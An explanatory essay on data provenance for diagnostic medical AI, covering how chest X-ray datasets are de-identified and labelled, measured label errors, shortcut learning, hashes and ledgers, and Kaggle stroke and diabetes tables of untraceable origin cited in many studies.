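# Data Provenance for Diagnostic AI in Medicine and the Use of Ledgers to Guarantee It

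## What data a diagnostic AI depends on, and what it means to know their origin

A diagnostic AI is a computer program that takes in data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a blood test or a clinical note, and suggests what is wrong. Its medical knowledge comes from many thousands of past cases with recorded answers, rather than from rules written by programmers. An automatic procedure adjusts the program, called a model, until its answers come close to the recorded ones. The model therefore depends on data from both the past cases it learned from and the new case a doctor gives it.

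People who rely on a diagnostic AI can seldom see where its data came from. Data provenance is the documented history of where, when, how and by whom a piece of data was created and changed. Hospitals and developers keep such histories unevenly, and some researchers have proposed storing them in tamper-evident records called ledgers, the best known of which are blockchains.

A diagnostic AI depends on four kinds of data. Training data are the past cases from which the model learns, and labels are the answers that go with them. Test data are labelled cases that developers hold back from training to measure how often the finished model is right. Clinical input data describe the patient whom the model is helping to diagnose.

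### An X-ray on its way into a model

Suppose a man with a cough had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in 2014. His X-ray could have entered MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,835 imaging studies from 65,379 of the department's patients (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Researchers still use the collection. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and two other large American sets, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health.

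The scanner saves the image as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. According to *VISION* (2024), the file bundles the picture with identifiers and other tags. The image's origin is best documented at this point, but a person or machine may already have entered a wrong tag. For example, the radiographer may have picked the wrong patient from a list. The hospital then keeps the file in an archive, where staff may correct a tag, merge two patients' records or move everything to a new system. Each of these steps can change the file or attach it to the wrong person.

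Before the image can leave the hospital, somebody has to remove whatever identifies the patient. For MIMIC-CXR, this meant cleaning the DICOM tags and any text "burned in" to the picture. Rule-based software also replaced each identifier it found in the radiologists' written reports with underscores. People then checked 2,238 of the reports by hand and found eight identifying words or fragments that the software had missed, according to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*.

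De-identification deliberately changes an image's content and cuts a link to its origin, so that nobody outside the hospital can trace the image back to the patient. How much other information is lost depends on who does the work. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* reports that the DICOM tags on its images were routinely wrong about whether an image contained burned-in text. Automatic text recognition was not reliable enough either, so the dataset's makers looked at every image and masked 97 with black boxes. They also covered the radiographers' abbreviations, and their file conversion irreversibly discarded any extra layers in the originals. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a large US collection, removes less. Its scripts follow a DICOM standard that strips protected information and preserves the other metadata, according to *Navigating the unseen peril*.

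Many developers never use the DICOM files. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes a second version of the Boston set that holds the same 377,110 images as compressed JPGs. JPG compression discards some pixel detail, and the remaining information about each image is stored in separate tables. A developer who loses or mismatches a table no longer has reliable information about the images.

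The X-ray still has no label. For MIMIC-CXR, software produced the labels by searching the radiologists' reports for 14 findings, including pneumonia and fracture. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* gives the codes as 1 for a positive mention, 0 for a negative mention, −1 for an ambiguous one, and a blank where the report does not mention the finding. A 1 under pneumonia therefore means that the software classified a mention of pneumonia in the report as positive. That label depends on the radiologist's judgement and choice of words, and on the software's text rules.

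Labels within one collection can also differ in origin. In CheXpert, a program extracted the labels from reports, but board-certified radiologists annotated 200 studies for validation (the checks developers run while tuning a model) and 500 for the final test, according to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. A user who combines these labels in one table, without a column for who or what made each one, can no longer tell which came from the program and which from radiologists.

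Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, scored four well-known imaging sets on whether they recorded the annotator's identity and credentials, the tool, the date and any review. CheXpert scored zero out of five, and the average was 0.4. Both researchers work for a company that promotes its own dataset standard, and the criteria come from that standard, so the exact totals call for some caution. Their attempt to repair one of the four sets, the lung collection LIDC-IDRI, is more telling. They converted 100 of its CT scans into their own format and wanted to name the radiologists who had marked the nodules, but the original project had anonymised them, so the best they could enter was "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel".

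Developers who want more images than one hospital can supply pool several datasets, and the same image can then appear more than once without being noticed. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) assembled about 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates, involving 65,000 images. One liver CT dataset, LiTS, also circulates under a second name as part of a larger benchmark. Two other collections, CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, include it too, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 later incorporated both of them. These counts are for CT and MRI. Pools of chest X-rays may contain more or fewer duplicates, but they can arise in the same way.

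Duplicates matter when the developer divides the pool into training data and test data. If one copy of the man's X-ray goes into each part, the developer will test the model on a case it was trained on, and the score will be too high. The same X-ray can be training data in one project and test data in the next, and only the developer's own list of which file went where shows how it was used. A model trained on pooled data might also learn to recognise a hospital instead of a disease, and without a record of sources its developers would struggle to find out. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested whether models could name the collection a chest X-ray came from, and concluded that dataset bias can exist even in large, carefully curated open sets.

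### The X-ray that the finished model reads

Some years later, a woman has a chest X-ray in a hospital that has installed the finished model. The scanner writes a DICOM file, the hospital's network sends it to the archive and the model, the model returns a finding, and a doctor reads it. Her name stays on the file, which has no label because the diagnosis is not yet known. The hospital may be far from where the data used to train or test the model were collected. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), on an AI system for reading chest X-rays in clinical practice, describes the Boston images in one appendix and lists three Chinese hospitals as its prospective study centres in the next.

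The image file may belong to another patient with a similar name, software may have resized or sharpened it, or somebody may have tampered with it. One bad image among hundreds of thousands in training will often make little difference to a model, though any difference it does make affects every later patient. A bad image used for diagnosis immediately misleads the doctor about the patient being examined.

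The doctor also depends on the model being the one its makers tested. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each medical model a verifiable digital identity, tied to metadata on data collection, curation, preprocessing, training and use. Developers would document every transformation of the raw data and every person involved, partly because the experience of the radiologists who outline a tumour can affect how well the trained model performs.

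### Provenance and audit trails

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defines provenance as "information about entities, activities, and people involved in producing" data or something else (Moreau and Missier, 2013, *PROV-DM*). Readers can use this information to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Medical papers have adopted the definition, including *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology* (Mathes, Ferber and colleagues, 2025).

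The standard, PROV-DM, defines a few terms for writing such histories. The man's DICOM file is an *entity*, and so is the JPG picture. The conversion is an *activity*, and the person, institution or software responsible for it is an *agent*. A *derivation* links the JPG to the DICOM file. A series of these statements can record the history from the scanner to the developer's training list. PROV-DM specifies the form of the statements but doesn't verify them, so a history can follow the standard and still be false.

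An audit trail has a narrower purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), written for drug manufacturers, defines it as a "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped electronic record" from which one can reconstruct how somebody created, modified or deleted a record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a near-synonym, *audit log*, which it defines as "a chronological record of system activities". An audit trail usually belongs to a system, whereas provenance belongs to the X-ray and ought to travel with it. The archive's trail would show who opened the man's file at two o'clock, and even a failed attempt to delete it, but not what happened to the file outside the hospital's computers.

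How far back a provenance trail must go is partly a matter of convention. In its 2024 guidance on electronic records in clinical trials, FDA recommends tying every item of data to an authorised originator, which may be a person, a device or a computer system. But when a reading reaches the trial through a patient's electronic health record, the agency accepts the record as the originator and does not expect the trial's sponsor to identify all the users and devices that contributed to it.

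### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) describes SHA-256, a common method that turns a file of nearly any size, such as a chest X-ray, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same 64 characters on any computer. Making one pixel slightly lighter or changing one letter in a tag produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of the character "1" begins 6b86b273, and that of "2" begins d4735e3a. Reconstructing the image from its hash is not feasible. Finding two files with the same hash would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. *Blockchain Technology Overview* estimates that this would take the entire Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, some 36 trillion years.

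If the Boston hospital had published the hash of the man's X-ray on the day of his visit, anyone with a copy could recompute it and compare. A match would show that the copy is the same bit for bit. A mismatch would show that something had changed, without showing what. Blacking out a name, converting the file to JPG and painting in a tumour all produce a mismatch, and the hash cannot rank them. Every legitimate step on the path therefore needs a fresh hash, together with a statement of how the new file came from the old one. (Kirchhoff and colleagues hunted for duplicates with *perceptual* hashes, a different tool, which give similar pictures similar fingerprints. Those help to find copies and are no use for proving that a file is untouched.)

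Anyone can compute a hash, so the hospital needs a digital signature to show that an X-ray came from it. The hospital holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Its computer hashes the X-ray and combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. A developer in another country hashes the received file and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the private key can generate the signature, so it can be used as evidence before a third party. The hospital must keep the key secret because a thief with a copy could sign forgeries in its name. The signature also does not detect mistakes made before signing, such as the radiographer picking the wrong patient from the list.

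### From a description to a guarantee

Much of what outsiders can learn about the origin of medical data comes from descriptions in papers, which can vary from one paper to another. Johnson and colleagues drew their patients from an emergency department. *From Bench to Bedside* describes the same collection as images of intensive care patients, presumably because MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. The number of X-rays in the set is 377,110 in most accounts, 377,100 in *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* and 357,167 in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. One of these differences may be an error and another a deliberate selection, but readers can't tell from the numbers alone.

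A checkable record, such as a list of files with a hash for each, lets the reader compare the data with what was recorded. Muthu and Shalen packaged their 100 CT scans with a SHA-256 checksum, so anyone who downloads the archive can confirm that it arrived intact. For clinical text, Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, propose a more detailed record, with a new hash logged after extraction, de-identification and clean-up, and signed checksums at release. They tried the scheme only on synthetic notes. Its attraction is that developers can share the log even when they cannot share the data, as is often the case in medicine. Users of MIMIC-CXR, for example, agree not to share its images, so the cardiomegaly study had to use similar X-rays from another collection as illustrations.

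Whoever writes a provenance record can also rewrite it. The keeper of a dataset could drop 500 inconvenient X-rays, recompute the hashes, sign the new list and replace the old one with it. Every file would match its hash and every signature would be valid, so a newcomer would have no reason to suspect a change. A provenance guarantee is provenance that an outsider can check without trusting the party that wrote it. In this case, it would have to let the newcomer discover that an earlier list existed.

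A ledger is an append-only record in which anyone who checks can detect whether an entry was later changed or removed, usually because hashes link the entries. A blockchain is a ledger that several parties keep jointly, using a fixed procedure to agree on each new entry.

If the keeper had entered the hash of the first list in a ledger, the second list could have been added but could not have replaced the first. The first list might still have been wrong, just as an unaltered X-ray can be blurred. The first question is therefore whether a diagnostic tool needs a provenance guarantee at all, or whether honest descriptions, ordinary audit trails and thorough testing on patients would be enough. If it does need one, the second question is whether a ledger can supply it, since many people may have handled an X-ray before anyone makes the first entry.

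## Data integrity and data quality are different guarantees

A matching hash proves that an X-ray file is unchanged, but not that it shows the right patient or carries the right label. Anyone relying on a diagnostic AI needs both assurances, which come from different people using different methods.

### Integrity, authenticity, completeness and quality

Data have *integrity* if nobody has changed them without authorisation since a stated moment. The evidence is a hash made at that moment and stored where a tamperer could not replace it, plus a signed record of any authorised change. A hash made when an X-ray reached the archive cannot show whether someone altered the file an hour earlier.

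Data are *authentic* if they come from the stated source. A digital signature provides the evidence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) uses "data integrity" for the assurance that a program fetched its data from a particular source, which is closer to authenticity as defined here. In the paper's example, a mechanism called an oracle can show that a report of rain in New York came from a particular weather website, but not that it is raining. The paper adds that a source's trustworthiness is often a good reason to trust its data.

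*Completeness* means that the dataset contains everything it should. Checking this requires comparing the dataset with an independent list, such as the radiology department's register of examinations. If the register has 1,000 chest X-rays and the dataset has 940, the other 60 need an explanation. Hashing the dataset would protect the 940 from undetected changes but wouldn't explain why the others are missing.

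*Quality* covers how complete, accurate and representative the data are, and how well they suit a stated use. Evidence of quality has to come from outside the file, for example from a second radiologist, a laboratory test or a comparison with the patients whom the model will serve. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software tools that compile statistics on large image collections and suggest which X-rays a person should check. Because quality depends on the use, a collection of adult X-rays may be excellent for testing a model on adults but useless for testing it on children.

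### Four cases

Suppose an X-ray still matches the hospital's original hash, shows the right patient and has a label that two radiologists have confirmed. The image is unaltered and fit for testing a model on that hospital's adult patients. A computer checked the hash in a fraction of a second, but confirming the label took both radiologists' time.

A file can also be unaltered but unfit for use. PadChest, a public collection of about 160,000 chest X-rays from a hospital in Alicante, contains an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found it while inspecting images by hand for *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They also found duplicates and patients with conflicting sexes in PadChest, and wrong ages and a plain grey image in ChestX-ray14, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset. If PadChest's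 makers had hashed the skull X-ray at release, the hash would still verify because the file has not changed.

Some changes improve a file even though they break its hash. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report from the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR that ends "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The labelling software marked pneumonia anyway, but two radiologists who looked at the image both recorded no finding. Changing that label from 1 to 0 would improve the file, but it would no longer match its original hash. Blacking out a patient's name also breaks the hash, but it makes the scan fit to share. The data keep their integrity despite the mismatch if the right person makes and signs for these changes.

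Other alterations are harmful, as when an attacker erases a tumour from an image or changes labels to make a model err, which is one form of data poisoning. Authorised changes can also do harm. Most public chest X-ray datasets store images at much lower resolution than hospitals use, and Rafferty and Rajan warn that this can hide small lung nodules. Reducing the resolution could hide a nodule even if the dataset's makers documented, hashed and signed every step.

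### A perfect score with ten missed patients

Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans, and 100 of them show disease. The labels mark only 90 of those 100 as diseased and the other ten as healthy. A model flags exactly the 90 scans labeled as diseased.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom a model flags. The model's sensitivity is 90 out of 90, or 100%, when measured against the labels, but its true sensitivity is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Every hash still verifies because the labels were already wrong when the developer hashed them and nobody has changed them since.

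A better model would flag all 100 diseased scans and nothing else. Its measured specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model leaves unflagged, would fall below 100% because the test would count its ten extra detections as false alarms among 910 supposedly healthy patients.

| | Sensitivity by the labels | True sensitivity | Specificity by the labels | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
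| Model that flags 90 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Model that flags 100 | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |

A hospital choosing by these test results would buy the worse model, and a small check of the labels might not prevent that. If a radiologist re-read a random 100 of the 910 scans labelled healthy, the sample would have about a 31% chance of including none of the ten missed patients.

The ten missed scans are also probably the faint or unusual cases rather than a random tenth. If the training labels came from the same process, the model will have learned to miss similar patients.

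### Measured label error in public chest X-ray sets

The origin of CheXpert's labels is well known. *CheXpert* (2019) states that its 224,316 X-rays date from between October 2002 and July 2017, and that a radiologist reviewed 1,000 reports to help choose the 14 observations the software should extract.

Rafferty and Rajan asked two board-certified radiologists whether they agreed with the labels on 120 of these X-rays and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, which uses the same software. The radiologists agreed with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels, and with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one radiologist agreed with 35% of the labels and the other with 15%.

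These figures are not error rates for the whole collections. The researchers took 20 images from each of six classes, so difficult diagnoses made up a much larger share of the sample than of the full sets, where normal X-rays are common. They also treated the software's "lung lesion" label as lung cancer, which may explain some of the low agreement in that class. The radiologists themselves disagreed on about a fifth of the images. Even so, the original reports suggest that the software was the main source of error. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and the report supported the radiologist's reading in 64 of those cases and the label in five.

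Better text-mining software would not be enough to make labels taken from reports agree with labels taken from images, because the two can disagree even when radiologists do all the labelling. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) studied 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled each image without seeing its report and each report without seeing its image, and a senior colleague resolved their disagreements about the images. Across 12 findings, 469 of the 794 positives in the image labels (59%) were negative in the report labels, and 245 of the 618 positives in the report labels (40%) were negative in the image labels.

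The radiologist who resolved the disagreements attributed many of them to missing context. A doctor writing a report usually knows why the patient came in, and can use that to decide whether a white patch is an infection or fluid. Someone labelling the image alone has to guess or choose a vaguer word. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, agreement between the two image readers was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same pair labelled reports, their agreement on the four main findings was between 0.80 and 0.94.

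The choice of label also changed which models ranked best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of models for detecting atelectasis, once by the image labels and once by the report labels. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. My example of 1,000 scans assumed somebody knew which 100 patients were ill. In practice, the "true" answer is often another set of labels, and a developer has to say which kind suits the intended use.

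### Models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

Correct labels do not guarantee good data either. A model may learn to rely on a feature that accompanies the disease in its training data but has no medical connection to the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) published the best-known early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH Clinical Center and a network in Indiana. They trained a model on X-rays from the first two and measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals it had trained on, and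 0.815 on those from Indiana.

Much of the high score came from identifying the hospital. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested their model on each hospital separately, so that identifying the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

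Another model correctly identified the source hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then varied the shortcut deliberately. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score on the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and its Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is the most convincing part of the study, because the images were equally genuine in both experiments and only the split of pneumonia cases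 between the hospitals had changed. The Indiana scores are imprecise, since that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The loss is also not inevitable, since models trained at one hospital did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models the same way as several published ones. All the X-rays with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and all those without it came from ChestX-ray14. A model could therefore identify the COVID-19 images by any feature that distinguished the two sources. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

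Many of the 408 images were cropped figures, some with arrows drawn on them, so they had been altered. The researchers' second training set is better evidence about genuine data. Its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain through a shared research team, but models trained on it also did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. To confirm what the models were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative images. This shifted the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

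They also warned that testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that predicts COVID-19 from a patient's sex will do better than chance at both without using any information from the lungs.

Shortcut learning is still a problem. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods for preventing it and describes the evidence for it as growing. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. They also found that a model trained on PadChest to detect pneumonia and other findings had an AUC of 0.944 on PadChest and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR. Some of that drop may come from the two collections' different labelling methods.

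Pedersen and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether MedCLIP, a model trained on both X-rays and text, relies on shortcuts to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a model can learn to spot the drain instead, which doesn't help patients who haven't been treated yet. An earlier model that they cite had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. MedCLIP's AUCs were 0.840 and 0.812, a much smaller gap, though the methods differed. The researchers still saw signs of shortcuts in how the model's confidence changed from layer to layer. However, software had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and when the team examined five images labelled "no drain", three showed a drain.

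### When provenance is evidence about quality

Provenance is most informative when it reveals a pattern across many files. A table listing the hospital and pneumonia label for each image would show, before any model was trained, that the hospitals' pneumonia rates were 34.2% and 1.2%. Zech and colleagues knew which hospital each image came from, but they learned about the scanners too late. Mount Sinai's wards used Konica Minolta scanners and its emergency department used Fujifilm, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed. The team noticed this only when they looked through the images, after a model had told the two departments apart with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could also have used the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. A record of each file's device and colour scheme would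 have let the team find this earlier.

Knowing who or what made a label is just as useful. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used. Different definitions may therefore explain part of the gap in pneumonia rates. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), a radiologist who relabelled samples from ChestX-ray14 had to adopt a permissive rule of his own because the dataset's original paper did not define each class explicitly.

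Who assembled a dataset can matter too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases. The collection assembled by computer scientists had both differences, and the three curated by medical professionals had neither. Because the paper tested only four collections, its result justifies no more than a closer look at who made a dataset.

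Information about the population can also hint at where a model will be weak. Only 6.3% of the patients in Rafferty and Rajan's PadChest sample were under 40, and their model had an AUC of 0.682 for this group, compared with 0.966 for patients aged 40 to 64. A developer who saw the age distribution might have predicted this weakness. But the same reasoning would have failed for patients over 65, who made up 62.6% of the sample, because the model's AUC for them was only 0.824.

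Provenance is usually silent about the individual case. The skull came from a known hospital, in a well-described collection, and nothing in its origin would distinguish it from the chest X-rays around it. A record that software produced a pneumonia label is a reason to doubt the label, but somebody still has to read the report or look at the image. And a shortcut that exists in every hospital, such as the drain, leaves no trace in a column of hospital names. (All of this assumes that the provenance record is itself true, which is a separate problem.)

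### Ten questions about a dataset

*The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness* (Chicco, Fabris and Jurman, 2025) proposes a single score for a dataset's documentation and quality. The score comes from ten questions that draw on the data requirements in the European Union's AI Act and on two earlier checklists. An assessor reads the dataset's documentation and scores each question from 0 to 1, for a total out of ten.

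Chicco and colleagues scored 12 biomedical datasets, including hospital records, heart and brain recordings, gene measurements and breast images. Two of the researchers scored each dataset separately, discussed their differences and averaged their scores.

| What the documentation should cover | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1. Origin, context and purpose | 0.85 |
| 2. Data protection and licence | 0.43 |
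| 3. Devices, medical centres and collection periods | 0.67 |
| 4. Meaning of all variables and values | 0.85 |
| 5. Patients' age, sex, ethnicity and genetic ancestry | 0.46 |
| 6. Sources of possible inaccuracy | 0.18 |
| 7. Noise, such as electrical interference | 0.16 |
| 8. Preparation, including cleaning and annotation | 0.56 |
| 9. A peer-reviewed article about the data | 0.80 |
| 10. Unrestricted online access and a permanent identifier | 0.89 |

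The average total was 5.86, and only five of the 12 datasets scored above 6. A Turkish set of records on the cancer mesothelioma scored lowest, at 2.7, and a set of gene measurements from lung cancer patients scored highest, at 8.1.

The documentation covered where the data came from much better than how they might be wrong. The averages for inaccuracy and noise were low even though one dataset, a collection of heart recordings released in 1989, scored 0.9 and 1. Without it, they would be about 0.12 and 0.08. Twelve hand-picked datasets can't represent all medical data, but most of these were public and had accompanying journal articles, so less prominent datasets may well be documented worse.

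The Venus score measures what the documentation covers, and the assessors do not re-read scans or recheck diagnoses. A dataset could get full marks on question 6 if its makers admit that a tenth of the disease labels are missing and explain how they know, while a dataset with perfect labels and no discussion of error would get zero. Datasets also earn points on questions 9 and 10 for publication and open access, which a hospital's private collection may lack for good reasons. Chicco and colleagues rightly single out CheXpert as an example of good documentation on question 1, but Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists rejected about half of the CheXpert labels they checked.

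## What has gone wrong with data of unknown origin and with altered data

The best-documented failures involve data that nobody could trace. Researchers have built medical models on tables and photographs of unknown origin, journals have published the results, and a few of the models may have reached patients. Most evidence about deliberate alteration comes from experiments in which researchers attacked their own models and scans, and some of the most alarming figures about it are estimates.

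### Two tables of patients nobody can trace

Kaggle is a Google-owned website where people compete to build models and anyone can upload a dataset. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, searched it for patient data. He found plenty, but no information about where it had come from. With his supervisor Adrian Barnett and two other colleagues, he examined two of the site's popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes.

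In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked both tables against nine items on data origin from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting medical prediction models. Both scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026). The uploaders had not recorded when, where, why or how the data were collected. One table came with a notice that it was for educational purposes only.

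Gibson and Barnett found thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values in the data, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Real hospital data have many gaps, because staff don't weigh every patient or order every test. An emergency doctor and an AI researcher discussed other anomalies in *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure about the study. The diabetes table covers 100,000 people but contains only 18 different values for blood glucose and 18 for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, so more than 5,500 people share each value on average. The two measures should also rise and fall together, since both reflect blood sugar, but in the table they are only weakly related.

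Some of these oddities could have innocent causes. Somebody may have deleted every incomplete record before uploading the table, or rounded the results so heavily that two people of the same age and sex could easily have identical rows by chance. The weak relationship between the two blood sugar measures is harder to explain. Gibson and colleagues concluded that they could not verify the authenticity of either table, which is a weaker claim than saying that someone invented the patients. The difference hardly matters to a developer, because data that may be invented should not guide anyone's treatment.

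Checking that the hash matched would not have exposed any of this, and a ledger entry made at upload would only have preserved the same empty description.

### How the tables spread through the literature

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models from one of the two tables (a version of their paper posted in February 2026 counted 124). The lead authors worked in 32 countries. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles went beyond testing algorithms and made practical recommendations. Most of the studies contained no ethics statement.

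Several articles did name a source for the stroke data, but the sources differed. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh. Others gave "prestigious healthcare organizations", clinical volunteers, or electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. A single table is unlikely to have come from all of these places, so at least some of the statements are probably wrong. It is risky to rely on provenance that is only stated in a paper, because a reader who saw just one of these articles would have found a plausible origin and had no particular reason to doubt it.

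*Benchmarking Ensemble Machine Learning Algorithms for the Early Prediction of Stroke* (2026), a preprint posted in January, appears to use the same stroke table and refers to "clinical cohorts" in its full title. It describes 5,110 records, 249 of them from people who had a stroke. A program that answered "no stroke" for everyone would be right 95% of the time. High accuracy on such a table is therefore weak evidence that a model works, and it doesn't show whether the patients exist.

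Researchers can be honest about their data even when they don't know its origin. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used 1,000 records from a public repository. The researchers wrote that they could not confirm whether the measurements came from real patients, were partly synthetic or were entirely made up, so they treated the data as a benchmark for comparing methods. Retraction Watch mentions one article, among those on stroke and diabetes, that also acknowledged the lack of provenance but made clinical recommendations anyway.

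Later researchers took the popularity of the tables as evidence of their quality. After Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for commenting on published papers, one article's corresponding author replied with a list of 25 others that had used the same data. Review articles also spread the problem. Gibson and colleagues found 86 reviews that cited the models, and Barnett described "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. In July 2026 a new preprint defended its use of the stroke table by citing the more than 100 articles that had already used it, a figure taken from Barnett's work criticising the table.

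### Did the models reach patients?

Gibson and colleagues reported evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and that a medical device patent cited another. Retraction Watch describes three claims that are probably the evidence of clinical use. According to one article, a hospital in Indonesia would use the model; according to another, the model had successfully diagnosed a stroke; and according to a third, the researchers were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. The patent belongs to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California.

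According to The Medical Republic, developers had built another 11 models into tools for computers or phones, and two stroke risk calculators were still online when the study came out. Anyone could have entered their age, weight and smoking status and received a number derived from the table.

None of this shows that a patient was injured. Authors who say that a clinic will use their model may be exaggerating, and a calculator on a website may have had few visitors. Gibson and colleagues also found no policy document that cited any of the studies. They warn that a bad prediction could deny someone a treatment they need or lead to one they don't. Such an injury would be hard to trace to the data, since a doctor who missed a stroke after using a calculator would have little reason to look up which table its makers had used.

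### Rambo in a stroke dataset

A third Kaggle dataset supposedly showed the faces of stroke patients. Its creator described it as 1,024 images of "different patients", for educational use. Barnett scrolled through it and recognised Sylvester Stallone as Rambo and again on a red carpet. George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig each appeared more than once, often in the same picture. The dataset also included children and infants.

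In *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, the blogger Smut Clyde (2026), a hostile but attentive critic of research fraud, quotes the uploader as saying they collected the pictures from Google Images for an experiment in generating images. Many came from plastic surgeons' before-and-after pages, and a few were drawings.

The medical error is more serious than the inclusion of celebrities. A reverse image search showed that many of the pictures were of Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the facial nerve that makes one side of the face droop. Bell's palsy can look like a stroke but needs different and usually less urgent treatment, so a useful stroke detector has to tell the two apart. A model trained on these pictures would learn to classify them as the same condition.

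*Scientific Reports* nevertheless published a paper in December 2025 that used the images to train a system for detecting strokes in real time, with the aim of "rapid clinical intervention". The paper also used a second set of face images, which has since disappeared from Kaggle. Gibson found the paper among the first results of a Google Scholar search for "Kaggle" and "stroke".

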